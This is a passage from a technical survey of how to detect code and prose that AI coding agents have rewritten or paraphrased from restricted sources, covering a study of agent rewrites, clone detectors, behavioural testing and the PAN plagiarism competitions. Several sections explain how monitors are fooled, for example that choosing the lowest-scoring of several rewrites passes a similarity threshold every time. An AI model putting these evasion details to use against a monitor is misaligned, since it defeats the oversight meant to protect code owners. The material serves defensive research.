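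Altai won on copyright, even though the court assumed that its programmers had access to the original. The Second Circuit's reason for filtering also applies to detectors. Programmers who work separately often arrive at the same efficient solution, so finding it in two programs may suggest independent creation as much as copying. The court sent Computer Associates' trade-secret claim back for reconsideration, because a rewrite with no copied code can still use someone's secrets. A company whose confidential code an agent has rewritten may therefore have a trade-secret case even where a copyright claim would fail.

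A coding agent can read the original and write the new version in the same session, so the two steps are separate only if someone enforces it. Some projects try to. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes PhotoCraft, an AI-built clone of Adobe Photoshop whose rules require agents to work only from public specifications and observed behaviour. After about two weeks it rendered 146 of 170 test files as Photoshop does, though its developers rated it only 25–35% ready for daily professional use. Wine, a reimplementation of the Windows programming interface written by hand under similar rules, took 15 years to reach version 1.0. Mandel and colleagues argue that the law had relied on this kind of work being slow and expensive, and that it remains unclear whether a model can ever count as clean, meaning unexposed to the original, when outsiders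 don't know what it was trained on.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, show that the worry about training data is justified. They gave four open-source models the opening lines of functions from their training data and asked them to complete the functions. A coding agent then ran each result and the real function on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorised in substance if at least 80% of the outputs matched, the wording differed, and a version of the same model from before that stage of training failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. A check on wording alone missed more than 90% of the functions this method flagged. The share is small, but a clean room is supposed to reduce it to zero, and no one can remove the original from a model already trained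 on it.

### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

To test how informative a low score is, Moumoula and colleagues gave every agent access to the original code throughout, so a low score could not mean that the agent had never seen it. They chose six popular copyleft Python projects of about 900 to 10,000 lines each.

Each run had two main stages, and no human edited the code. In the first, a researcher opened a copy of the project in a code editor, pasted in a fixed request to rewrite it, and told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. In the second, the agent ran a behavioural harness, a fixed set of five or six tests that give the original and the rewrite the same input and compare their outputs. The agent repaired the rewrite until it passed or the run ended. During repairs, the agent could still read the original but was not allowed to copy modules from it or call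 it.

The request had three versions. The first was for a line-by-line rewrite with new names and the same file layout, the second also included a change of programming style, and the third was for a new architecture from the ground up. Five agents carried out all three on Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping program, producing 15 rewrites. Three of the agents then did the ground-up rewrite three times on each of the six projects, producing another 54.

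The initial rewrite of Deep-Live-Cam took a median of 18 minutes and the repairs another 15. All 15 rewrites passed the harness, but only one did so without repairs. Median similarity to the original was 64% for line-by-line rewrites, 51% for rewrites in a new style, and 22% for ground-up rewrites. This order did not hold for every agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22% or less on all three requests, while GPT-5.4 mini scored highest, at 75%, on the ground-up rewrite, apparently because it left old files in the folder.

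Researchers have no agreed threshold for comparing whole repositories. Moumoula and colleagues used 25%, which is well above the level of unrelated code, since rewrites of different projects scored at most 10.5% against each other. Of the 54 ground-up rewrites, 42 scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed the harness.

| Project | Purpose | Median similarity | Range | Below 25% | Passed harness |
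|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | Swaps faces in video | 9.1% | 1.8–29.4% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Algo | Sets up a private network | 6.8% | 2.2–48.2% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek | Browses and codes on its own | 14.0% | 5.7–28.3% | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| ChatTTS | Generates speech | 16.5% | 9.1–36.7% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | Translates scientific papers | 11.1% | 4.8–19.0% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
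| Heretic | Removes refusals from language models | 26.0% | 5.5–80.4% | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Passing the harness doesn't show that a rewrite reproduces the whole program. The tests run only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a rewrite could pass and still lack features or behave differently in code the tests don't run. The results do show that agents can cheaply reproduce a program's main functions in code that looks new.

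Scores also varied widely between runs of the same agent with the same request and project. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote Algo three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in scores, compared with 14% for the project and 0.1% for the agent. The remaining 25% came from particular combinations of project and agent. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold, so the verdict depended on the run.

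Some of this variation arose because agents carelessly left old files behind or restructured the code again during repairs. One rewrite of Heretic rose from 11.2% to 80.4% during repairs. But repetition still explained 52% of the variance when Moumoula and colleagues excluded Heretic, where old files had survived. The agents also chose a new architecture each time, and rewrites from a single combination differed in length by a factor of up to 4.6.

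The agents ran on small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models would probably pass the harness more often and leave fewer old files behind, lowering the scores further. Most of the projects were applications that call machine-learning libraries for the difficult parts. An agent might find it harder to disguise a program like chardet, whose value lies in its own algorithms.

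Catching one rewrite doesn't help much with finding others. The median similarity between two rewrites of the same project was 8.0%, or 5.5% when both scored below 15% against the original.

### What the task imposes and what the original leaves behind

A rewrite may keep smaller traces of the original even when the tokens no longer match. Moumoula and colleagues looked for the outside libraries that the program imports and for a fingerprint of distinctive facts, such as unusual text strings and numbers, the names of library functions, and named settings.

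In a comparison with unrelated projects alone, both the fingerprint and the imports looked like excellent evidence of disguised copying. Rewrites kept 48% of the original's fingerprint, while the other five originals contained 13% of it. For imports, the figures were 54% and 10%. Even among the 42 rewrites that scored below 25% on JPlag, 93% kept more of the fingerprint than any unrelated project did.

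The comparison with independent implementations removed this advantage for the fingerprint as well as for imports. For each project, one of the researchers wrote such a program, called a control, from a specification and the harness. On average, the controls contained slightly more of the original's distinctive facts than the rewrites did. (For this comparison the researchers used a larger set of facts, so the numbers below differ a little from the 48% above.)

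| Project | Facts in the rewrites | Facts in the control | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | 41.5% | 44.0% | −2.5 |
| Algo | 49.3% | 17.8% | +31.5 |
| AgenticSeek | 42.4% | 71.1% | −28.7 |
| ChatTTS | 49.0% | 42.9% | +6.2 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 31.5% | 48.0% | −16.5 |
| Heretic | 53.2% | 74.1% | −20.9 |
| Average | 44.5% | 49.7% | −5.2 |

A simple sum explains the reversal. Suppose a program shares a portion *b* of the original's imports by coincidence, a further portion *t* because it does the same task, and a further portion *o* because its writer had the original. Then:

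- unrelated project: *b* = 10%
- independent implementation: *b* + *t* = 54%
- rewrite: *b* + *t* + *o* = 54%

Subtracting the unrelated projects' score from the rewrites' score gives *t* + *o*, or 44 points. Subtracting the independent implementations' score instead gives *o* alone, which is about zero, so all 44 points come from the task. For example, any face-swapping program will import OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, whoever writes it. Comparing the rewrites only with unrelated projects would therefore make the effect of a shared task look like strong evidence of copying.

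The way researchers choose distinctive facts can make this worse. Moumoula and colleagues preferred facts that were rare among their six originals. Because the six do very different things, the rarest facts mostly come from each one's task. The filtering step in *Altai* is meant to remove such material before the comparison, and a test against independent implementations uses data to identify what to remove.

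The fingerprint was no better than imports at detecting rewrites. Its AUC for telling rewrites from controls was 0.40 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.67), against 0.45 (0.28 to 0.65) for imports. The ranges are wide because there were only six controls, so a weak signal might have gone unnoticed.

The controls are the weakest part of the study. There was one per project, and the same person wrote them all after reading the originals. Some of their overlap with the originals may therefore come from memory, which would hide a difference between rewrites and independent work. The same person also extended the controls after the first results were in, although without looking at the lists of facts. On Deep-Live-Cam, this moved the rewrites from 8.3 points ahead of the control to 2.5 points behind. A control also counted only if it scored 0% on JPlag. Independent programs need not meet that condition,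 and it may have led the controls' author to avoid natural choices.

Algo is the exception in the table. Its control left out a large part of the original, which would explain some of the gap. But when the researchers looked only at the one module that both programs cover, the rewrites still kept about 26 points more of the original's facts than the control did. Some programs may contain choices that the task doesn't require and that survive a rewrite. A monitor would have to identify those choices separately for each program it protects.

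Better controls would come from several authors, or from the same agent working from a specification in a folder without the original. Meeus and colleagues did something similar to the second option when they used an earlier version of each model, so that the two versions differed mainly in their exposure to the code. Nobody has yet reported such a comparison for whole repositories, so it isn't known how similar an agent's work would be to the original if the agent had never had access to it.

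### How to read a similarity score

The results from the 54 ground-up rewrites can be used to estimate how likely a program is to be a copy, given its score. Suppose a monitor checks 100 rewrites like these and 100 independent implementations, and that the independent implementations all score below 25%, which is plausible for whole repositories but not for short, standard routines. About 78 of the rewrites would also score below 25%, so a program scoring in that range would have a 44% chance (78 out of 178) of being a copy, compared with 50% before the test. The 22 programs scoring above 25% would all be copies.

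Very low scores are somewhat more informative. Only 6 of the 54 rewrites scored below 5%, whereas at least half of the comparisons between unrelated projects did. But very low scores are more informative only if the agent stops at its first attempt and isn't trying to lower the score. In all 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored 17.2% or less, so anyone who could choose the lowest-scoring of three rewrites would pass a 25% threshold every time, and a pass would then carry no information.

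A high score is therefore evidence of copying, and a monitor can reasonably stop a file that scores 60% against restricted code and ask for an explanation. It shouldn't clear a file for scoring 5%, because a low score is almost no evidence either way. Chardet's 1.29% is compatible with both independent work and a rewrite by an agent that had the old code open. Blanchard's transcripts, which list the files Claude read and when, are much better evidence of where version 7 came from.

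## Detecting code copied into another programming language

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the TypeScript source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine software update. The leak contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), and Anthropic attributed it to human error in packaging the release. Within hours, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to produce a Python version called claw-code. A Rust version soon followed.

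Anthropic sent copyright takedown requests to GitHub. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that GitHub at first disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate, and that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 copies of it. The requests concerned direct copies of the TypeScript, and claw-code stayed online.

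Jin's *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), an early README for claw-code, calls the project a clean-room rewrite that copies no proprietary source. It also says that Jin first studied the leaked code, and it lists a command that checks the new version against a stored copy of the leak. In *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (2026), the lawyers Gregg and Koustenis object that the reader and the writer were not kept separate, because the AI system that wrote the new version had received the leaked code as input. Claw-code's makers cite audits that found no Anthropic code in it, but Jenkins considers their finding legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code. When Gregg and Koustenis wrote, in April, Anthropic had not sued and no court had ruled on a rewrite of this kind.

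So by Jin's own account, the Python version was not an independent implementation, though it is less clear how much of the original it reproduced. Gregg and Koustenis describe an overnight rewrite of 512,000 lines. The README describes much less, a port that followed the original's file layout, subsystem names and lists of commands and tools but was not yet a working replacement. A monitor could therefore have found this copy by searching for the command and tool names, which survive a change of language unless the agent replaces them.

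Another Rust version, *CLAURST*, came closer to a clean-room rewrite. According to its README, one AI agent read the leaked source and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the program from the specification alone. The specification covered the original's architecture and data flows as well as its behaviour, so the second agent may have reproduced design choices that it would have had to make itself from a looser description.

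### Four types of clone

Researchers call a pair of code fragments that are the same or similar a code clone. Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, give the usual division into four types. Take this function, which adds up a customer's payments and skips refunds:

```python
def total_paid(payments):
    total = 0
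    for p in payments:
        if p > 0:
            total += p
    return total
```

A Type 1 clone is identical except for comments and spacing:

```python
def total_paid(payments):
    total = 0

    for p in payments:
        if p > 0:          # skip refunds
            total += p
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone may also have different names:

```python
def add_up(items):
    s = 0
    for x in items:
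        if x > 0:
            s += x
    return s
```

In a Type 3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements:

```python
def add_up(items):
    s = 0
    count = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > 0:
            s += x
            count += 1
    print(count, "payments")
    return s
```

A Type 4 clone does the same thing with little or no text in common:

```python
def receipts(ledger):
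    return sum(max(entry, 0) for entry in ledger)
```

The border between Type 3 and Type 4 clones is vague, so some researchers grade Type 3 clones by how much of the text matches. They call a clone very strong if 90% or more matches, strong at 70–90% and moderate at 50–70%. Below 50%, they put Types 3 and 4 in one group.

A translation usually counts as Type 4, even if the translator changed as little as possible. Here is `total_paid` in TypeScript, line by line:

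```typescript
function totalPaid(payments: number[]): number {
    let total = 0;
    for (const p of payments) {
        if (p > 0) total += p;
    }
    return total;
}
```

A programmer can see the resemblance, but tools that match tokens or character strings cannot detect it. JPlag has a separate parser and set of tokens for each language, so a Python token never matches a TypeScript one. MOSS compares strings of characters, which differ between the two languages even after spaces are removed and every name is replaced by V. The line that starts the loop becomes `forVinV:` in Python and `for(constVofV){` in TypeScript, and the longest string they share is `for`.

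A shared set of tokens for both languages would catch this translation, because the loop, the condition and the assignments come in the same order. It would not catch the code that an agent might write when asked for natural TypeScript:

```typescript
function totalPaid(payments: number[]): number {
    return payments.filter(p => p > 0).reduce((sum, p) => sum + p, 0);
}
```

The library functions `filter` and `reduce` now replace the condition and the loop. A detector for translated code therefore has to match programs that differ in structure as well as vocabulary.

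### Counting features and comparing library calls

One early answer was to compare things that most languages have in common. CLCDSA, a detector that Nafi, Kar and colleagues published in 2019, takes two programs in different languages and reduces each to a list of counts from its grammatical structure. For the three longer and shorter versions above, some of these counts might be:

| | Python original | Line-by-line TypeScript | Natural TypeScript |
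|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assignments | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Library calls | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A neural network trained on pairs of programs that people had labelled takes both lists and classifies the programs as clones or not. CLCDSA also compares the library functions that each program calls. Function names differ between languages, so it compares the functions' documentation instead. For example, Python's `append` and Java's `add` both put an item at the end of a list, and the two languages' manuals describe this in similar words.

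The counts work well for literal translations and badly for natural ones, as the last column suggests. They also do little to distinguish short functions, since thousands of unrelated ones have one loop and two assignments. Library calls are more reliable when the structure changes but, like the imports that Moumoula and colleagues studied, they depend mostly on the task.

### Embeddings that ignore the language

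Later detectors use a neural network to learn which features to compare. C4, which Tao, Zhan and colleagues published in 2022, starts with CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code in six programming languages. CodeBERT turns each program into an embedding. Contrastive training then adjusts the model so that programs that do the same thing have similar embeddings, even if they are in different languages, and other programs have less similar ones.

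A common form of the training objective works on one program *a*, its partner *b* in another language, and a batch of other programs:

loss = −log [ exp(s(a,b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a,k)/τ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The sum runs over the partner and the other programs *k*, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model must tell them apart. Suppose a Python function has a similarity of 0.5 with its Java partner and 0.6 and 0.4 with two unrelated Java functions. With τ = 0.1, the partner's share of the sum is 24% and the loss is 1.41. If training moves the similarities to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the partner's share rises to 99% and the loss drops to 0.01.

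Like the index in MOSS, embeddings also make it practical to search a large collection. SSCD, the system that Chochlov and colleagues tested, computes one embedding per function and uses an approximate search to find the nearest ones. A monitor could embed its restricted code once, whatever languages it is written in, and then embed only what an agent tries to send.

Chochlov and colleagues started from 76 models and tested the suitable ones on public datasets and private commercial code. On the commercial code, the best single model was the 110-million-parameter version of CodeT5+. It found 552 real clones at a precision of 39.71%, twice that of CodeBERT, which implies that roughly 840 of its candidates were wrong. Combining two models raised the best precision to 46.91%, so more than half of the candidates were still wrong.

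These figures cover clones in general, copied or not, and the tests did not involve translation. Models trained on several languages tended to find fewer clones, which is discouraging for using this method across languages. Adding parameters alone did not help either.

### Asking a language model to judge

A monitor can also show both programs to a general language model and ask whether they do the same thing. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested nine models this way on PolyHuman, a new dataset of programs that people wrote in C++, Java and Python for 5,035 programming contest problems. For each problem, the dataset includes three solutions in each language, two that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. A pair counted as equivalent if both solutions had passed and as different if only one had. The models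 received the problem and both programs, and had to answer yes or no.

The best of the nine models, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly classified 81–85% of the equivalent pairs in different languages and 87–93% of the non-equivalent ones. Several small models were useless as judges. Mistral 7B classified every equivalent pair as equivalent, but also about 99% of the non-equivalent ones, so a test using only clones would show perfect recall and miss the false positives.

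o4-mini made more errors of both kinds on harder problems. For pairs in the same language, its rate of yes answers fell from 83% on the easiest problems to 54% on the hardest when the programs were equivalent, and rose from 6% to 33% when they were not. When the researchers tested it on 900 pairs three times each, its answer changed for 162 of them. It also answered yes more often when two programs looked alike on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity in wording and structure, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty and for whether the programs were equivalent. An agent that restructures a program while translating it would therefore make a yes answer less likely, even though the program does the same thing.

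Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also judged 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Both models were right about the same 19 pairs, and all three were wrong about 24. Today's best models would presumably do better than o4-mini on the full set, but the test does not show by how much.

### Small models and unfamiliar data

A company may not want to send its confidential code to an outside model. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Khajezade, Fard and Shehata (2026) trained two models small enough to run on a company's own machines, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The larger model, DeepSeek-R1, compared pairs of programs step by step and gave a verdict on each pair. The researchers kept only the 10,671 answers with the right verdict and trained the small models to reproduce both the reasoning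 and the verdict.

Much of the benefit of distillation was that the small models gave usable verdicts more often. Qwen gave one on only 24.3% of pairs in Rust and Ruby before training, and on 67.7% afterwards. For problems from a different source than the training data, Phi-3's rate on Python and Java rose from 34.6% to 53.8%. To get a verdict every time, the researchers put the model's reasoning into a second prompt and checked whether the model gave "yes" or "no" the higher probability. Adding a small classifier to the model reduced the time from hours for written answers to minutes, but distillation then improved the results in only 50–62% of cases.

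The small models learned only from pairs that DeepSeek-R1 had judged correctly. Removing wrong verdicts and failed requests left 6,603 of the 10,000 Python and Java pairs. The hardest translations are probably rare among the remaining pairs.

Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, show how badly a detector can do outside the data it learned from. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

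F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

UniXcoder, a model trained on Java clones from the BigCloneBench dataset, had an F1 score of 0.940 on that dataset but 0.269 on pairs of Java and Python programs. Half of those pairs were clones, so flagging every pair would have scored 0.667. Unless most of the pairs it flagged were false positives, UniXcoder found fewer than one in five of the clones.

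Their remedy is to train one copy of UniXcoder on each dataset and merge the two copies without further training. For each weight (a number that training adjusts), the method calculates how much each copy changed from the shared starting value. It sets small changes to zero. If the two copies changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger change. It then adds a fraction of the remaining changes to the starting value. Suppose a weight of 0.50 rose to 0.58 in one copy and fell to 0.47 in the other. The method drops the fall and adds half of the rise, so the merged weight is 0.54.

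| UniXcoder | Same language (Java) | Java and Python | Average of the two | Clones written by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BigCloneBench only | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.605 | |
| Merged | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.865 | up to 0.609 |
| One model trained on both datasets | | | 0.927 | 0.151 |

The merged model keeps most of the skill of both copies, and a company could build it from other people's models without access to the code those models were trained on. In the last column, even the 0.609 is below what a program would score by flagging every pair, since half of the pairs in that test were also clones. None of the models had trained on clones written by GPT, and an agent's translation may be just as unfamiliar to a detector trained on code written by people.

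### What the benchmarks count as a clone

Most of the scores above come from datasets built out of contest solutions or other programs with the same task. This table compares them with what a monitor would need:

| Dataset | Pairs labelled as clones | Pairs labelled as different |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues' Java and Python pairs, from the CLCDSA data | Solutions to the same contest problem | Solutions to different problems |
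| Khajezade and colleagues' pairs, from Project CodeNet | Accepted solutions to the same contest problem | Accepted solutions to different problems |
| PolyHuman | Two correct solutions to the same problem | A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem |
| A test for copying | An original and a rewrite of it | An original and an independent implementation |

In the first two datasets, a detector can do well by recognising each program's topic. For example, it can tell a program for computing shortest routes from one for sorting names without understanding anything else about the code. This shortcut doesn't work on PolyHuman, because the programs in every pair are attempts at the same problem.

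But all three label independent work as a clone. If two contestants independently solve the same problem, one in Java and one in Python, a perfect detector flags the pair. If the detector's standard were strict equivalence, as in PolyHuman, it would also fail to flag an agent's translation that contained a bug. These detectors can shortlist files that do the same job as restricted code, but someone then has to find out where each file came from.

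Many of BigCloneBench's labels are also wrong. Its makers searched a large collection of Java code for functions that perform certain tasks, such as copying a file, and human judges confirmed which ones did. They then labeled any two functions that performed the same task as a clone pair, whatever else the functions did. For example, one function might copy a file as a small step in installing a program, and another might do it while making a backup. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) checked 406 random pairs from the group with less than 50% matching text and concluded that 93% did not have similar functionality.

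This group is the one that matters for detecting disguised copies. A model that scores 0.94 on BigCloneBench has partly learned to reproduce the benchmark's labels, including the wrong ones, which may be one reason UniXcoder did so badly elsewhere. BigCloneBench was designed to measure how many known clones a tool finds, and it is still useful for clones that share more text.

### Running both programs

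Another approach compares what the programs do. The monitor picks some inputs, runs both programs on them, and checks whether the outputs match. Differences in language or structure don't affect the comparison. Meeus and colleagues used this method to find functions that models had memorised in substance, and the behavioural harness of Moumoula and colleagues did the same for whole repositories.

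`late_fee` takes three values and its rewrite `surcharge` takes an account, so a person or an agent has to write a short adapter before the monitor can give both the same input. A program like Claude Code, which edits files and calls a language model over the internet, needs a sealed test environment and a stand-in for the model that always gives the same replies.

A faithful translation may also produce slightly different outputs. Suppose an agent translates `late_fee` into TypeScript and rounds with `Math.round(fee * 100) / 100`, the usual idiom. For a balance of 6.25 that is 11 days overdue, the fee before rounding is 0.125. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit and returns 0.12, while the TypeScript version returns 0.13. A monitor that required identical outputs would count the translation as a different program, so it should accept a difference of a cent.

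Running the programs can't settle every case either, because no program can decide equivalence in general. The proof is short. Take any program, call it `search`, that produces no visible output, and put it into the first of these functions:

```python
def first():
    search()
    return 1

def second():
    return 1
```

The two functions are equivalent if `search` eventually stops, and different if it runs forever. A tool that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. A tool can still prove equivalence for some pairs. For example, `late_fee` has no loops, so a tool could compare it with a translation case by case.

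For most real programs, a monitor has to rely on a limited number of tests. One different output proves that two programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs only make a large difference unlikely. If two programs disagree on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests find no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, ten tests find no disagreement about 90% of the time, and 300 tests find none about 5% of the time.

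The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. For example, a version of `late_fee` might charge the higher rate from day 30 instead of day 31. If the monitor picks days at random between 0 and 365, even 300 tests have a 44% chance of never trying day 30. Testing the days on either side of each limit in the code, here days 10, 11, 30 and 31, would find the difference.

The labels in contest datasets have the same weakness, because a solution is labeled "correct" if it passed a limited set of tests. Sun and colleagues examined 72 pairs that o4-mini seemed to have misclassified and found that the label was wrong in 17 of them.

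The bigger difficulty for a monitor is again that correct programs written independently produce the same outputs, so even a thousand matching outputs are no evidence of copying. Matching errors are better evidence. Suppose the bank's brochure sets the higher charge for customers with two or more defaults, but `late_fee` tests for more than two. A programmer working from the brochure would charge customers with exactly two defaults correctly, but a translation of the bank's code would probably undercharge them, as the original does. A few shared mistakes of this kind are good evidence that a program came from the original, unless its writer could have learned about them in another way, such as from customers' bills.

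## Tracing paraphrased text to its source

A monitor can compare two programs by running them and checking their outputs, but with prose it has to compare the texts themselves, after first finding the right text to compare with. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) treats these as separate tasks. Source retrieval searches a large collection for the documents that a suspicious document draws on. Text alignment matches passages in the suspicious document to passages in one source. The matches need not be one to one, because a writer can merge several paragraphs into one or spread one paragraph over several.

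PAN is a workshop series on text forensics that has run public competitions since 2007. Its 2025 competition tested alignment and its 2026 competition tested retrieval, both on text that language models had paraphrased.

### Searching by words

BM25 is a long-established formula for ranking the documents in a collection by the words they share with a query. To check a suspicious text, a monitor can use the whole text as the query. The score of document D for query Q is:

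score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in D, |D| is the length of D, and L is the average length of a document in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, the fraction for a document of average length is 1 if the word occurs once, 1.57 if it occurs three times, and never more than 2.2, so each repetition adds less than the one before. Long documents get less credit for each word because they are more likely to contain it by chance.

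IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the N documents contain the word, then:

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose a company has 10,000 memos of equal length, one of which is the memo about closing the Leeds plant. Five of its words might have these weights:

| Word | Memos containing it | Weight | In the lightly edited version | In the rewritten version |
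|---|---|---|---|---|
| dip | 20 | 6.19 | yes | no |
| seasonal | 50 | 5.29 | yes | no |
| Leeds | 100 | 4.60 | yes | no |
| March | 2,000 | 1.61 | yes | yes |
| the | 9,990 | 0.001 | yes | yes |

Counting only these words, the lightly edited version scores 17.7 against the original and the rewritten version scores 1.6. BM25 would easily find the source of the lightly edited version. It would probably miss the source of the rewritten version, because 2,000 memos mention March, and any that also mention Yorkshire or a factory would rank above the original.

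### Searching by meaning

Embeddings can close this gap, since a model that has learned that Leeds is in Yorkshire and that a plant is a factory should place the two versions close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results, and |a| is the length of *a* as an arrow in space. Suppose the Leeds memo's embedding is (3, 4, 0), the rewrite's is (4, 3, 0), and the embedding of a memo about the March holiday rota is (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5, so the Leeds memo has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with the rewrite and 12/25, or 0.48, with the rota memo. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. SPECTER, which PAN's organisers used to find related papers, produces 768 per document.

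An embedding captures the topic of a text better than its details, so a memo about closing a different factory would also lie close to the Leeds memo. BM25 captures details better than topic, so many systems use both. Their scores are on different scales, so systems often combine the rankings instead, using reciprocal rank fusion. Each method gives a document 1/(60 + rank), and the system adds the two. A document that ranks 1st by BM25 and 40th by embedding gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. A document that ranks 5th on both gets 2/65, or 0.031, so it ranks higher overall.

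After this fast search, a slower model can rerank the best candidates by processing each one together with the suspicious text. Reranking doesn't always help. In the 2026 competition, one team's combined search scored 0.613 on the main measure. The score fell to 0.491 when the team used the reranker's order instead, but rose to 0.642 when the team averaged the reranker's scores with the original ones.

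### Matching paraphrased paragraphs

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset they built from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. They paired each paper with the most similar other paper they could find, then replaced some paragraphs of the second with paraphrased versions of paragraphs from the first. They used versions of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral to write the paraphrases. In most prompts they asked only for a paraphrase, but in 30% they asked for as little overlap in wording as possible, and in 10% they also supplied the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit in. The dataset had 78,038 pairs of papers.

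Systems had to mark the copied passages and match each to its source. Recall and precision here are measured by amount of text. The organisers also ran the systems on PAN's 2012 data, which predates language models that could paraphrase.

| System | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping word sequences (the 2012 baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
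| Linq, an embedding model for search | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Team yukino, averaged word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.48 | | |
| Team foshan-university, sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui, several similarity measures | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Team jrluo, word overlap and a trained classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Word overlap found 8% of the paraphrased text and Linq found 82%, at almost the same precision. Linq took each paragraph, found the closest one in the other paper, and marked the pair if their similarity exceeded a threshold chosen on training data.

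The good results did not carry over to the 2012 data. Foshan-university's recall fell from 57% to 3%, and the old word-overlap baseline got the best overall score. Part of the reason is that the 2012 data contain whole copied paragraphs, whereas PAN's older datasets also included copied sentences and fragments. Linq still found 45% of the copied text, but it reported each case about eight times, in pieces, and PAN's overall score penalises that heavily. A monitor with thresholds set on one kind of document is therefore likely to have different error rates on another.

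The dataset was designed so that in a fifth of the pairs, a language model had rephrased some of the second paper's own paragraphs and nothing came from the first. A detector of AI authorship would flag these papers even though they contain no copying. The embedding baselines built on Llama and Qwen2 marked such innocent paragraphs more often than real copies, and in Llama's case twice as often. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to their choice of closely related papers, whose paragraphs are similar to begin with. A company's memos are also often about the same few subjects, so a monitor that compares them by embedding is likely to have the same problem.

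### Finding the sources of a merged paper

PAN's organisers changed the task for 2026. Bevendorff and colleagues considered inserting paragraphs into a finished paper unrealistic, and the inserted paragraphs too easy to detect with embeddings. They also thought the exact boundaries of a copied passage matter less once a model has paraphrased it heavily.

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four language models write whole papers from two to four sources each. Each model first merged the abstracts of two sources and cut the result to about a third of its length, with instructions to make it read like a single piece of work. It then wrote a full paper from the short abstract and the text of both sources. To add another source, it merged the finished paper with the next one in the same way. Systems had to find the sources of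 200 of these papers in a corpus of 100,000.

The main measure, nDCG@10, gives credit for each true source in the first ten results, with more credit for sources that are more important or ranked higher. It then divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. The source the model merged last counts most because it left the strongest traces.

| System | nDCG@10 | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 100 |
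|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP: BM25 and embeddings, searching sentence by sentence | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.963 |
| Team ENGsTF: BM25, embeddings and a blended reranker | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.840 |
| Team FosuAI: BM25, searching paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | 0.630 | |
| BM25 on the whole paper | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| Linq embeddings on the whole paper | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.726 |
| Matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.220 |

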